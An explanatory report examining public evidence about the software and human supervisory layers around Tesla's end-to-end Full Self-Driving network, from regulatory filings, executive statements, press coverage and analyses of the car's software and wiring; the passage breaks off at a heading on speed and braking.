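# What is publicly known about the supervisory layers in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

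## What is Full Self-Driving, and what counts as a supervisory layer?

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driving software made by Tesla, the American electric car maker. Once the driver enters a destination and switches FSD on, it steers, accelerates, brakes, changes lanes, takes motorway exits, responds to traffic lights and turns at junctions. Tesla sells it to car owners as FSD (Supervised), which requires an attentive person in the driver's seat. A version of the software also drives Tesla's robotaxis, which have carried passengers in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

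Before 2024, programmers had written much of the code that decided how the car should drive. Tesla said that neural networks replaced this code, some 300,000 lines by its count, in version 12. Nobody can read through a neural network the way an engineer reads through rules, so it matters a good deal what else, in the car or around it, can limit or stop the network. Tesla has not published the architecture, so outsiders have to infer it from regulatory files, manuals, crash reports and the car's own software.

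### The supervised car and the robotaxi

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, lists the hardware: eight cameras with a 360-degree view, an onboard computer with a custom chip, satellite positioning and motion sensors, plus a cabin camera and a steering-wheel torque sensor for monitoring the driver. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. FSD now relies exclusively on cameras to detect the road ahead, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects in the United States and collects crash reports. FSD therefore has no radar data to check the cameras against when their view is poor.

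The SAE J3016 standard, from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car controls its steering and speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 4, the system drives without a human supervisor within set conditions. Tesla classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2 and correctly points out that the standard assigns levels by the maker's design intent and doesn't measure capability. The same network could therefore be Level 2 in one car and Level 4 in another, depending on who or what must respond when it fails.

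Tesla is attempting something close to that. The month before the Austin launch, NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) that it understood Tesla to be developing an automated driving system (ADS) based on FSD (Supervised), and asked the company to state the system's SAE level. ADS is the regulators' term for a system that does the whole driving task. By October 2026, the agency was using the term for Tesla's robotaxi service. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns Tesla robotaxis, both Model Y and Cybercab, "with the Automated Driving System (ADS) engaged". The Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot simply take over the driving.

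Texas law also puts the robotaxis at Level 4 or above, though the state is largely taking Tesla's word for the level. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5, and since May 28, 2026 a company has needed an authorisation to carry passengers commercially without a human driver. Tesla's registration covered 42 vehicles on that date, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). An applicant for authorisation acknowledges a written statement that, among other things, the vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition" (in practice, a stable stop) if the driving system fails. The Miami Herald described the process as self-certification.

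### From modules to one network

The older design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate programs. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts where they will move over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The programs pass along data that people can read, such as a box around a pedestrian or a line for the car to follow. An engineer can add a rule between any program and the next, such as one that rejects every path that runs through a pedestrian's box.

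An end-to-end network learns to turn camera images into driving actions, without hand-written driving decisions in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that during training, the error at the output travels back through the entire model, so all its parts adjust together. In their account, the network first imitates competent human drivers, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for safety margins and smoothness, especially in rare situations that human driving data hardly covers. Tesla's own documents mention both methods, but not in enough detail to reconstruct the training.

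The phrase "end-to-end" describes how a network learns, but not what runs beside it in the car. An end-to-end driving network can still receive a speed ceiling as an input or have an emergency brake downstream of it. Tesla tells European regulators that a neural network is "at the core of" FSD (Supervised), which leaves room for other software around the core but doesn't specify how much there is. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that a single network replaced the entire driving stack in version 12, but they are two academics in Sydney writing about Tesla at second hand. Their figures also need care, since they credit the fleet with tens of billions of miles by early 2026, while Tesla's own submission gives 6.5 billion.

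The versions that matter here are these:

- **Version 11, November 2022.** Tesla began the rollout on November 11. It was the first version to use a single software stack, according to the news site Teslarati; motorway and city driving had until then run on different software.
- **Version 12, 2024.** The first version that Tesla presented as end-to-end.
- **Version 13, end of 2024.** It took in higher-resolution video, at about 36 frames a second.
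- **Version 14, 2025.** Release 14.1.4, of November 23, 2025, moved navigation and routing into the network, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025). Release 14.3.1 followed on April 14, 2026 with an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage, as Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026) records, and 14.3.8 in late August.
- **Version 15, November 2026.** The first customers received it on November 21, with a wider release planned for December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. It went initially to newer Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, as Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, reported. The newest release is 15.0.2, which adds stability fixes and no listed features, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSDv15.0.2开启推送，Model Y长续航首批更新* (2026).

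So most owners' cars are probably still on version 14 in early December 2026. Much of the public evidence is about earlier releases, and findings about version 12 or 13 may not apply to a car on sale today.

### Where a supervisory layer can act

A supervisory layer is any software or person outside the driving network that limits, checks, overrides or stops it. The candidates in Tesla's cars differ in where they act.

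| Where the layer acts | What it does there | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| On what the network is asked to do | Sets a goal or a bound in advance | Speed profiles, which the driver selects to change how fast and how assertively FSD drives; "vision max speed", which can raise the car's maximum above the speed limit the system has determined; limits on where and when a robotaxi may run |
| On the network's output | Alters or replaces a command before the car carries it out | Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision; caps on steering, braking or acceleration, if there are any |
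| On the sensors | Judges whether the cameras see well enough | The degradation detection system, meant to notice poor visibility and warn the driver |
| On the driver | Keeps the human attentive and reacts if that fails | The driver monitoring system: cabin camera, steering-wheel sensing and warnings |
| Through people | Lets a person step in | The driver; the safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in a robotaxi; the remote assistance operator, an employee elsewhere |

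Training does not count as a supervisory layer. Penalizing a network for running red lights during reinforcement learning changes the network itself, but doesn't add a separate check to catch it if it still runs one. The boundary between the network and the software around it also changes between versions. Route planning used to be a separate component that supplied the network with a route, but Tesla says it moved into the network with release 14.1.4.

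Some functions are hard to classify. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 can slow down for a speed camera, and that if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, the car remembers the preference. Tesla ships the network to the whole fleet, so the preference is presumably stored in separate software. It is not publicly known whether that software supplies the preference to the network as an input or constrains the network's output.

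NHTSA asked Tesla several of these questions in May 2025. It asked for the maximum speed, acceleration, braking and steering angle that the robotaxi system may command, for the conditions that only staff monitor, and for the limits on what a remote operator can make the car do. The agency sent another letter about the Austin service on July 1, and Tesla responded in meetings. According to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), that response is subject to a request for confidential treatment and has no public version.

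When a controller is too complex to verify, safety engineers' standard approach is to add a much simpler program that they can test thoroughly or even prove correct. The simpler program takes control whenever the complex one goes outside safe bounds. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a related design from the chipmaker Nvidia, in which a learned driving system runs alongside a rule-based one and an evaluator switches to the rule-based system when confidence drops. This switch is only as reliable as the confidence estimate, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

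### How much each kind of evidence can prove

Seven kinds of evidence bear on Tesla's supervisory layers. Roughly from most to least reliable, they are regulators' findings, regulatory submissions, owner's manuals, software analyses, crash reports, observed behaviour and executives' remarks. On some questions, the only evidence available may be one of the weaker kinds.

Regulators come first among the sources because they can compel answers and don't sell cars. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that does not answer fully. It can also establish that a layer exists and that it failed in specific crashes, as it did for the degradation detection system. But the agency works largely from the manufacturer's data. NHTSA recorded that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling prevented a uniform count of relevant crashes, and it suspects under-reporting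 as a result. An open investigation is also not a ruling. The agency wrote that the incidents "raise concerns" and moved the case to the next stage.

In a regulatory submission, a company argues its own case to an authority that can refuse approval and punish false statements. The submission is therefore good evidence of which functions exist and what they are for, especially where the company admits something unfavorable. It is weaker evidence of how well those functions work, because the company has an interest in presenting them favorably.

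Owner's manuals and release notes show what Tesla tells drivers to expect. They are also where the company is most careful about responsibility. The notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*, from August 2026, still include the warning that FSD "does not make your vehicle autonomous". These documents seldom show whether a behaviour comes from the network or from code around it. The performance claims in release notes also can't be treated as measurements. For example, Tesla says version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but doesn't give the starting rate.

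Analyses of the car's software and wiring give the most direct evidence of how the system works. Someone who extracts the code can show that a given release contains a component, which no manual will do. Finding the component doesn't prove that it is active or that it overrides the network when the two disagree, and the next update may remove it. On questions of architecture, a careful software analysis can be better evidence than the manual, but it ranks lower here because outsiders can rarely repeat the work.

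A crash report can prove that the layers together did not prevent a particular collision, and sometimes who was in control, but it is poor evidence of how often such events happen. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office pointed out that Tesla receives no data through its automated pipeline when a crash destroys the car's communications, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data.

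The car's observed behaviour almost never proves which part of the system produced it. Nedelea recounts that on an early drive with version 15, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt said the car braked for a person running across a parking lot before he had seen them. Either the driving network or emergency braking may have applied the brakes, and the two can look the same from the driver's seat.

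Executives' remarks rank last as evidence, although they are often the most explicit statements about the architecture. They are brief, promotional and unaudited. In its correspondence with Tesla, NHTSA objected to public statements that implied more autonomy than a Level 2 system has, citing one from August 2025 that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Such a remark shows what the company wanted people to believe on that date. It is more credible when a filing or the software supports it, or when it is against the company's interest.

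### The Article 39 dashboard

The Article 39 dashboard is the fullest of Tesla's public submissions. Article 39 of the European Union's vehicle-approval regulation lets a national authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows it is at least equally safe. Tesla wrote the dashboard to make that case for FSD (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved in April 2026.

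FSD conflicts with UN Regulation 171, which governs this kind of driver assistance. Tesla argues that a network whose trajectory comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization" cannot fit rules made for deterministic systems, and it asks for five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres by itself without asking for hands on the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads, provided that the car can monitor the driver visually. A third would let such a manoeuvre go ahead regardless of the driver's detected state. The other two would allow cornering forces above the regulation's limit and, in certain cases, speeds above the detected speed limit. These requests are more useful for identifying supervisory layers than the safety statistics are, because Tesla had to specify which restraints it did not want.

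Tesla admits that the statistics have limits. Its fleet-wide comparisons separate road types but do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they use it more on highways. In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were highway miles, against 46% of miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. Tesla therefore calls its results "observational associations" and says they are not causal estimates. The comparisons also measure a driver and a car together, so they cannot isolate what the network would do with nobody watching. Tesla itself credits the safety record partly to driver monitoring and to what it calls "context-aware system limits". In the dashboard, Tesla refers the regulator to a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI work, for a closer account of the end-to-end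 approach.

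## What did Tesla say the networks replaced?

Tesla's claim that neural networks replaced its hand-written driving code comes from a handful of statements by the company, its chief executive Elon Musk, and Ashok Elluswamy. One statement covers only city streets, and others cover only the code that planned and controlled the driving. None of them establishes whether functions such as emergency braking moved into the network. Much of the press and some researchers repeated the claim without these limits.

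### The claims in order

LatePost's *A big gamble after Tesla's layoffs!*, from May 2024, reports that before version 12, neural networks already handled perception in Tesla's cars, while prediction and planning still relied partly on engineers' rules. In 2021 Tesla presented a neural network that could plan a path, but it only advised the planning module, which contained hand-written rules and made the final decision.

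In early August 2023, Musk announced that that arrangement would end. In a post on Twitter (now X), quoted by the electric vehicle news site Electrek, he called vehicle control the final piece of FSD's "AI puzzle". He predicted that solving it would drop ">300k lines of C++ control code by ~2 orders of magnitude". The old rules were written in C++, a programming language. His prediction covered only control code.

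Later that month, Musk livestreamed a 45-minute drive around Palo Alto in his Model S, using an unreleased version 12, with Elluswamy in the car. About 20 minutes in, the car tried to run a red light and Musk took over. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's statement that no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, give cyclists room or stop at a stop sign. He said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and there was "basically none of that in version 12". In the fuller quotation in Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), the 300,000 lines refer to version 11's "control stack", the programs that decided how to drive. That matches his earlier post and is a much narrower claim than one about all the code in the car.

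Musk gave his most precise account in January 2024, in a remark that the investment firm Bond later reproduced. He said that Tesla was using AI to recognise objects and, for the first time, for "path planning and vehicle controls", and that neural nets had replaced 330,000 lines of code.

Tesla worded its release notes to customers more carefully. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes them as saying that version 12 "upgrades the city-streets driving stack to a single end-to-end neural network", replacing over 300,000 lines of "explicit" C++. According to LatePost, an owner who looked into the software package found that version 11 still handled high-speed driving. An engineer in the industry suggested that this was because highway rules are simpler, and a conventional system refined for years may be safer there than a new network whose worst performance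 is poor. Cars running early releases of version 12 sometimes hit kerbs and damaged their wheels, which had rarely happened with earlier versions.

Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that Tesla replaced its hand-written highway code with neural networks at the end of September 2024. For several months before that, version 12 used end-to-end networks in town and hand-written code on the highway. If highways accounted for most FSD miles in 2024, as they did in North America in 2025, the hand-written code still handled most of the miles in cars with version 12 during those months.

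Overlooking this gap can distort comparisons between versions. In January 2025 Musk praised data from volunteer drivers in which highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 under the various 12.5 releases to 724 under version 13.2. Hetzner pointed out that some of the 12.5 releases predated the highway switch, so part of the increase came from comparing hand-written code with a network. On city streets, where both versions used a network, the figure rose from 21 miles to 40.

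Elluswamy gave the fullest technical account in October 2025, in a video talk to a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Tesla refers European regulators to this talk. Elluswamy described one large network that takes in camera pixels, the route, the car's speed and other motion data, and produces the next action. The car no longer performs "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries, he said, so no separate stage passes a list of objects to a planner. He estimated that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must reduce to roughly two, for the next steering and acceleration.

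His main argument for this design is that engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. He showed a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. One rule would keep the car out of the oncoming lane and another would keep it out of puddles. To choose between them, a program would need a penalty for breaking each rule, and the right penalties depend on how far the car can see and whether anything is coming. He also said that passing results from perception to planning loses information, especially about uncertainty, and that a single network runs in a predictable time, which matters in a moving car.

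In its 2026 submission to European regulators, Tesla uses the phrase "at the core", which is a weaker claim than Musk made in 2023. But the submission is broader in another way, because it lists collision avoidance, safe distances, and traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of learning from good human drivers. That would put the traffic code inside the network. Tesla also describes a "multi-layered safety architecture" around the driving and argues that FSD's safety doesn't depend on flawless performance. Its statement that the trajectory is "based on a continuous probabilistic optimization" may describe either how Tesla trains the network or a calculation that the car repeats as it drives. If it is the latter, something in the car scores possible paths.

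### Are 2,000 or 3,000 lines left?

Articles about version 12 often add that 2,000 or 3,000 lines of C++ survived. The higher figure probably goes back to Musk's post of early August 2023, which forecast that 300,000 lines would shrink by two orders of magnitude, to about 3,000. Reporters began to alter the claim almost at once. Dnistran (2023), in *Tesla Working On “Final Piece Of The FSD AI Puzzle”*, wrote that the number of lines would fall by over 300,000, which would leave few or none. After the August drive, a blog post, Finxter's *[BREAKING] Tesla Car Drives Elon Musk in Epic Livestream (FSD V12)*, gave "about 3 thousand lines" not as a forecast but as the size of the code in the car Musk was using.

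The original source of the 2,000-line figure is unknown. Longport's *No code, only neural networks! Tesla FSD's major update*, from November 2023, attributes it to Musk during the drive, but the passages that Kothari and Tesla Oracle quote from the drive contain "basically none of that" and not the figure. In May 2024, LatePost repeated the figure as "more than 2000 lines", less than 1% of the original, without naming a source.

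Even a reliable line count would reveal little about how far hand-written code can still constrain the network. A programmer can cap a car's speed in one line, and that cap would apply however large the network is. Three thousand lines, or about 50 printed pages, could hold many braking thresholds and conditions. Tesla has also never explained what it counted. If the original 300,000 lines did not include the code for emergency braking or driver monitoring, the remaining count would not include it either, even if Tesla had kept that code.

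### How "driving decisions" became "the entire stack"

Some reporters kept to the release notes. Chen, in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, wrote that the new network would get drivers through city streets. Others were less careful. Freethink's headline, *Tesla’s new self-driving software throws out its old code entirely*, was unqualified. In October, Fortune (2024) described version 12 as the first to remove C++ rules "entirely", although Hetzner later reported in the same magazine that the highway rules had gone only days before that article. Tesla Oracle claimed in its headline on the August drive that Tesla had used "not a single line of code" to build the software, but its article mentioned the code that selects training videos.

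Musk is partly to blame for the impression that the networks replaced all the other software. *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* (Fox, 2023) quotes him during the drive contrasting the "pure AI version" with an older "mixture of normal software and AI". He also said, without qualification, that there was "no line of code". He was talking about roundabouts, speed bumps and stop signs, but anyone who heard only that sentence could reasonably have thought he meant the whole system.

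In their academic account, Nebot and Berrio Perez make an equally broad claim, writing that the network replaced the "entire driving stack", "from camera inputs to vehicle actuation" (the physical movement of steering and brakes). A "stack" is a set of programs that work together, and Tesla had used the word for the software that drove on city streets. Readers will naturally take the "entire" stack to include the emergency brake.

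Researchers have had little to check the claim against. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), a survey, notes that Tesla had published no official research documents on its motion planning and had presented the work only at workshops and conferences. The survey could only speculate that Tesla's planning was end-to-end, and it concluded from the available information that the planning used occupancy networks, which estimate which parts of the space around a car are filled. In October 2025, Elluswamy described occupancy as an optional extra output, so either the design had changed or the survey's conclusion was wrong. In both cases, the citations about Tesla's architecture lead back to Tesla's own presentations.

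### What the claims cover

Taking Tesla's statements at their word, and leaving the press accounts aside except for the date of the highway switch, the position is roughly this:

| Function | What Tesla has said about its replacement |
|---|---|
| Recognising vehicles, lanes and signs | Networks did this before version 12; since then, by Elluswamy's account, it has not been a separate step |
| Choosing a path and speed on city streets | A network replaced the C++ code in version 12 |
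| Choosing a path and speed on highways | Outside the version 12 release notes; a network took over in September 2024 |
| Navigation and routing | In the network since release 14.1.4 |
| Turning the network's output into motor torque and brake pressure | No clear statement |
| Setting the maximum speed | Tesla says that FSD adjusts it, but not which software does so |
| Automatic emergency braking | No statement that the driving network replaced it |
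| Noticing that the cameras see poorly | No statement that the driving network replaced it |
| Monitoring the driver | Tesla presents it as a separate safety measure |

Tesla did not mention emergency braking in these statements. It may have left that function unchanged, or the subject may not have come up, so the omission is weak evidence either way. But the statements don't prove that layers like emergency braking are gone.

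The fifth row matters because the form of the network's output affects how much other software can check. Elluswamy usually describes the output as steering and acceleration, whereas Tesla told European regulators about a "driving trajectory". A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point. Other software has to turn it into commands and could check it first, for instance by testing whether the path crosses a space that another system reports as occupied. A steering angle and acceleration give a checker much less to work with, because they describe only the next instant. In the ICCV talk, Elluswamy said that the network was "requesting" about 4 metres per second squared of braking when a car ahead spun out. Other software could in principle reject a request, but one verb in a talk is weak evidence that Tesla's software can do so.

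### Rules that moved into the training data

A company can delete a rule from the car's code and still impose it on the network by choosing the network's training data. On the August drive, Musk said that when version 12 handled a situation badly, Tesla gave it more video of that situation from good drivers. Tesla Oracle reported that the software that selects the clips combines AI and ordinary code.

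In a February 2026 conference talk, transcribed as *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data every day, most of it too dull to be worth collecting. In the ICCV talk he listed ways to find the rest: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what then happened. People who write triggers decide what the car will learn, much as people who wrote C++ rules once decided what it would do.

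Stop signs are the clearest example. Musk said during the drive that about 5% of human drivers come to a complete stop, and his companion corrected him to 0.5%, according to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*. In Kothari's version, 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's, 0.5% stop fully at all of them, so many more could stop fully at some. If Kothari's version is right, a random sample of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign would contain about five legal stops and 995 rolling ones, and a network that imitated the sample would learn to roll through stop signs.

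Tesla therefore had to depart from plain imitation. According to Kothari, Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla did not explain how. It could have trained the network mostly on the rare examples of drivers stopping fully, or repeated those examples until they outweighed the rest. Later versions also use reinforcement learning, in which Tesla could penalise a rolling stop directly. Any of these methods would put a traffic rule into the network without adding code for stop signs to the car.

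The result is a tendency rather than a rule. On that same drive, the Model S slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. It was running an early test version, so the incident is weak evidence about cars on sale today. It does show that the special training did not guarantee a full stop, and that no other part of the software forced one that time.

Earlier versions of FSD contained a coded feature that let the car roll through some stop signs. This led to a recall in 2022, and Tesla switched the feature off. Engineers could do this without retraining anything, and could confirm by reading the code that the behaviour was gone. A network that has learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers has no separate feature to switch off, so Tesla has to retrain it and test it at many stop signs to measure how often it still fails to stop. Tesla can then give a regulator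 a failure rate but can't confirm that the behaviour is gone, and the next retraining may change the rate.

Elluswamy's argument against written rules is also weakest here. He is persuasive about puddles, because the right choice depends on the scene and nobody could list every case in advance. A stop sign requires no such judgement, because the law already states the rule precisely enough to program. A network can do the difficult part, which is recognising the sign and the place to stop, while a simple program enforces the stop. The end-to-end approach doesn't rule out this division of labour, but Tesla hasn't said whether it uses it.

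### Does anything check the network's intermediate outputs?

In the ICCV talk, Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt the end-to-end network to predict 3D occupancy, objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, as well as driving actions. They can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision. He said this helps them interpret the model and "sort of gives some guarantees" about the safety of the whole system.

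If the car produced these outputs while driving, a small program could act as a supervisory layer by checking the network's planned path against its occupancy estimate and blocking any path through occupied space. Both outputs would come from one model, however, so if the network failed to detect a pedestrian, its occupancy estimate would probably show empty road too, and the program would let the car go ahead. The check would catch only cases in which the network detected an obstacle but still planned a path through it.

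Elluswamy has not described a check of this kind. He told the ICCV audience that the control actions are "the only thing that actually matters in the car" and that everything else is auxiliary. In *Ashok Elluswamy* he explained that engineers can attach this reasoning to the network during training and detach it when the car drives, or keep it for debugging. Part of the reason is that a car that wrote out its reasoning at every moment would react too slowly. He did say at ICCV that the model could reason for longer when a situation required it, but the same network would then be checking its own output.

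The guarantees he has in mind seem to come mostly before release. In a June 2026 workshop talk, transcribed as *Tesla* (2026), he gave the example of a car that parks too close to a white car beside it. Engineers can check the network's 3D reconstruction to see whether it misjudged the geometry, and correct it through reinforcement learning. Tesla also runs new versions in a simulator, a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras and responds to the car's steering and braking. In one case, an older version had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver had intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, which gave the pedestrian and dog more room. Tests like these can keep Tesla from releasing a bad version, but they cannot stop a released version from making a mistake.

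Elluswamy mentioned one check that operates in the moving car. He said in *Tesla* that each car has two main chips with redundant power and sensor connections, that each chip holds a copy of the networks, and that they "sort of cross check each other". If one chip fails, the other can take over. This protects against broken hardware but much less against bad decisions, because two identical networks with the same camera images will usually make the same mistake. He added that when both chips are working, Tesla uses both for "higher levels of intelligence", so they may not be doing identical work. He did not say what the car does when they disagree.

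## What have analyses of the car's software and wiring found?

Independent analysts have found signs of ordinary code that limits steering in Tesla's cars, and several points where more such code could act. They have not shown that any of this code limits the driving network in version 12 or later. The most detailed public account of the driving networks covers version 13, and there seems to be no comparable account of version 14 or 15.

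### What an outsider can examine

Tesla updates its cars by sending them a software image, a complete copy of the programs and data to be installed. Someone who obtains an image can list its files, compare them with the previous release, read the settings and work back from the compiled programs to something like the original code. The best-known person doing this is a Tesla owner who posts as greentheonly, or "green". Analysts have found driver-monitoring settings and a component named "Vision Failsafe Ranker" in such files.

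The file for a trained network is much less informative, because it consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Green reported 7.5 gigabytes of networks on the processor that does the driving in version 13, which would be about 7.5 billion weights at one byte per weight. No single weight stands for a rule such as "stop at a red light". An analyst can see how large a network is and perhaps what form its inputs and outputs take, but would have to test it on video of many junctions to learn what it does at red lights.

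An analyst who finds a speed cap in ordinary code, by contrast, can state exactly what it does. Software analysis is therefore better suited to finding supervisory layers than to judging the network they supervise. But failing to find a layer is only weak evidence that none exists, because a software image contains many programs and nobody outside Tesla has published a full survey of an image's contents.

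Analysts can also record the messages that the car's computers send one another over shared wiring, called the controller area network (CAN) bus. Comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, maintains *opendbc*, a collection of files that define these messages for many makes of car, with code for reading them and sending commands. A recording shows the driving computer's final request, so if code inside that computer had already reduced the value requested by the neural network, only the reduced value would appear on the bus.

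### Green's findings on the driving software

In late December 2020, green examined release 2020.48 and saw that Tesla was moving the job of estimating which road user had the right of way from C++ code to neural networks. C++ code had done this in the first FSD betas that October. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla is migrating from programming logic to Neural Net* (2020) reported the finding, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Is Migrating From Programming Logic To Neural Nets* quotes green's guess that Tesla was making the change "bit by bit".

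So Tesla was using networks to make driving decisions about three years before version 12. Hand-written rules probably still acted on the new network's output, since the system Tesla presented the following year used such rules to make the final choice of path. Tesla says it has since replaced the planning code.

Green's next detailed findings concern versions 12 and 13. They depend on which computer a car has: Hardware 3 (HW3), which Tesla introduced in 2019, or its successor Hardware 4 (HW4), which Tesla also calls AI4. Each has two processors, or nodes, named A and B. Singh, in *Tesla’s FSD V13 Pushes HW4 Hardware Capabilities; End of Line for HW3?*, relays green's figures for the size of the networks on each node:

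| Software and computer | Networks on node A | Networks on node B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 on HW4 | about 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Version 12.6 on HW3 | 1.2 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Version 13 on HW4 | about 2.3 GB | 7.5 GB |

According to Singh, node B runs the end-to-end driving, and its networks more than tripled in size between versions 12 and 13 on HW4. Green also counted 135 networks in both 12.6 and 13.2.

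That number seems to conflict with the "single end-to-end neural network" in the version 12 release notes, but both may be accurate. The notes covered only city-street driving, and the other networks may do other jobs, such as monitoring the driver. Tesla's tools may also split one large network into many files. Some of the 135 could provide an independent check on the driving network, but their number and size don't show whether any of them does. These findings therefore don't show any hand-written code acting on the network, or a place where it could act.

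The overlap is also consistent with Tesla's description of version 13 as a complete rewrite. Yun-Ta Tsai, an engineer on Tesla's AI team, made that claim in late 2024 in posts that Teslarati reproduced, and described the new design as "direct photons to control". Singh attributes the overlap to Tesla's work to fit version 13 to HW3, so the shared networks may have been new in version 13 and later added to 12.6.

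All of this became public through one analyst's posts, and nobody seems to have published independent measurements to check it. Tesla has since moved navigation into the network and changed its training, so it is unclear whether version 14 still divides the work between the nodes in the same way.

### The messages that steer and brake the car

The driving computer sends requests to separate controllers that operate the steering, motors and brakes, each with its own software. Tesla's alerts, which are short coded entries in the car's log, make it possible to infer how those controllers handle a request. Tesla's *MODEL S ALERT CODES* explains that an alert can record normal behaviour as well as a fault.

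The website of Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, publishes the texts of many alerts. The texts probably come from Tesla, because the company's manual page *Troubleshooting Alerts* uses codes of the same form. They describe conditions and consequences but not the software behind the alerts.

The steering request makes a good example. It travels in a message named DAS_steeringControl, from the driving computer to the controller of the electric power steering. Suppose the computer requests five degrees to the left. Three parts of the message matter here:

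- **The requested angle.** This is the only part that comes from a driving decision.
- **A counter.** It changes from one message to the next, so that the controller can recognise an old message arriving again.
- **A checksum.** The computer calculates this number from the rest of the message. The controller repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the message was damaged on the way.

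If the message doesn't arrive, the steering controller stops accepting outside requests for a steering angle, according to Tessie's *EPAS3P_a086_dasMia*. It does the same if the counter or checksum is wrong, according to EV Fault Code's *EPAS-D077*. It may also reject requests if it loses contact with the module that controls the airbags and seat belts, a condition that Tessie's *EPAS3P_a096_rcmMia* describes. If nothing is wrong, the steering motor turns the wheels.

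This code is almost certainly hand-written, and it can reject requests from the driving computer. But its checks cover the condition of the message and the car, so a well-formed request to steer into a wall would pass all of them.

The checks probably apply whatever software is driving, because they run in a separate controller. openpilot, a driving program unrelated to Tesla's, provides some evidence for this. In 2024 a contributor proposed adding support for the Model 3 and Model Y in *Tesla Model 3 / Model Y Car Port (Clean)*. The contributor reported that the necessary messages were all on one bus, but would not vouch for cars with HW4. By May 2025, comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.9.9*, listed every Model 3 from 2019 to 2025 and every Model Y from 2020 to 2024 as supported, a range that includes cars with HW4 and cars with the earlier computer. The notes also credit Tesla with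 imposing "high standards" on the steering and speed interfaces. Since openpilot can evidently use these interfaces, they are unlikely to have been built around one version of Tesla's network.

#### A limit on the steering angle

According to the alert description in Tessie's *APP w040 autopilotAngleSaturated*, the driving computer compares the requested angle with the largest it permits at the car's current speed. If the requested angle is larger, Autopilot disengages and a chime sounds.

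The limit has to depend on speed because a car's sideways acceleration in a turn is its speed squared divided by the radius of the turn. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) experiences 0.5 metres per second squared, which passengers barely notice. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the same curve would require 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. A program can reject a request for that turn without understanding the scene.

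Among public findings about the car's software and wiring, this alert comes closest to showing that hand-written code overrules the driving software, but it doesn't prove this for version 12 and later. The text refers to Autosteer, an older lane-keeping function that Tesla also sells separately from FSD. The alert covers models from the 2012 Model S to the newest Model Y, so it predates the end-to-end network by years. Tesla may apply the limit to everything that steers the car, or only to Autosteer.

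A related alert, *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*, concerns how fast the steering turns, and Tessie describes its trigger in two different ways. In the description, the computer has detected a *request* to turn the steering faster than the maximum, which would be a check on the driving software's output. Under "cause", the trigger is the car's *current* steering rate over the last 250 milliseconds, which would measure what the wheels were already doing. Either way, Tesla's software contains a numerical limit, but it is unclear from the text whether the limit alters a command before the car carries it out.

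#### Speed and braking

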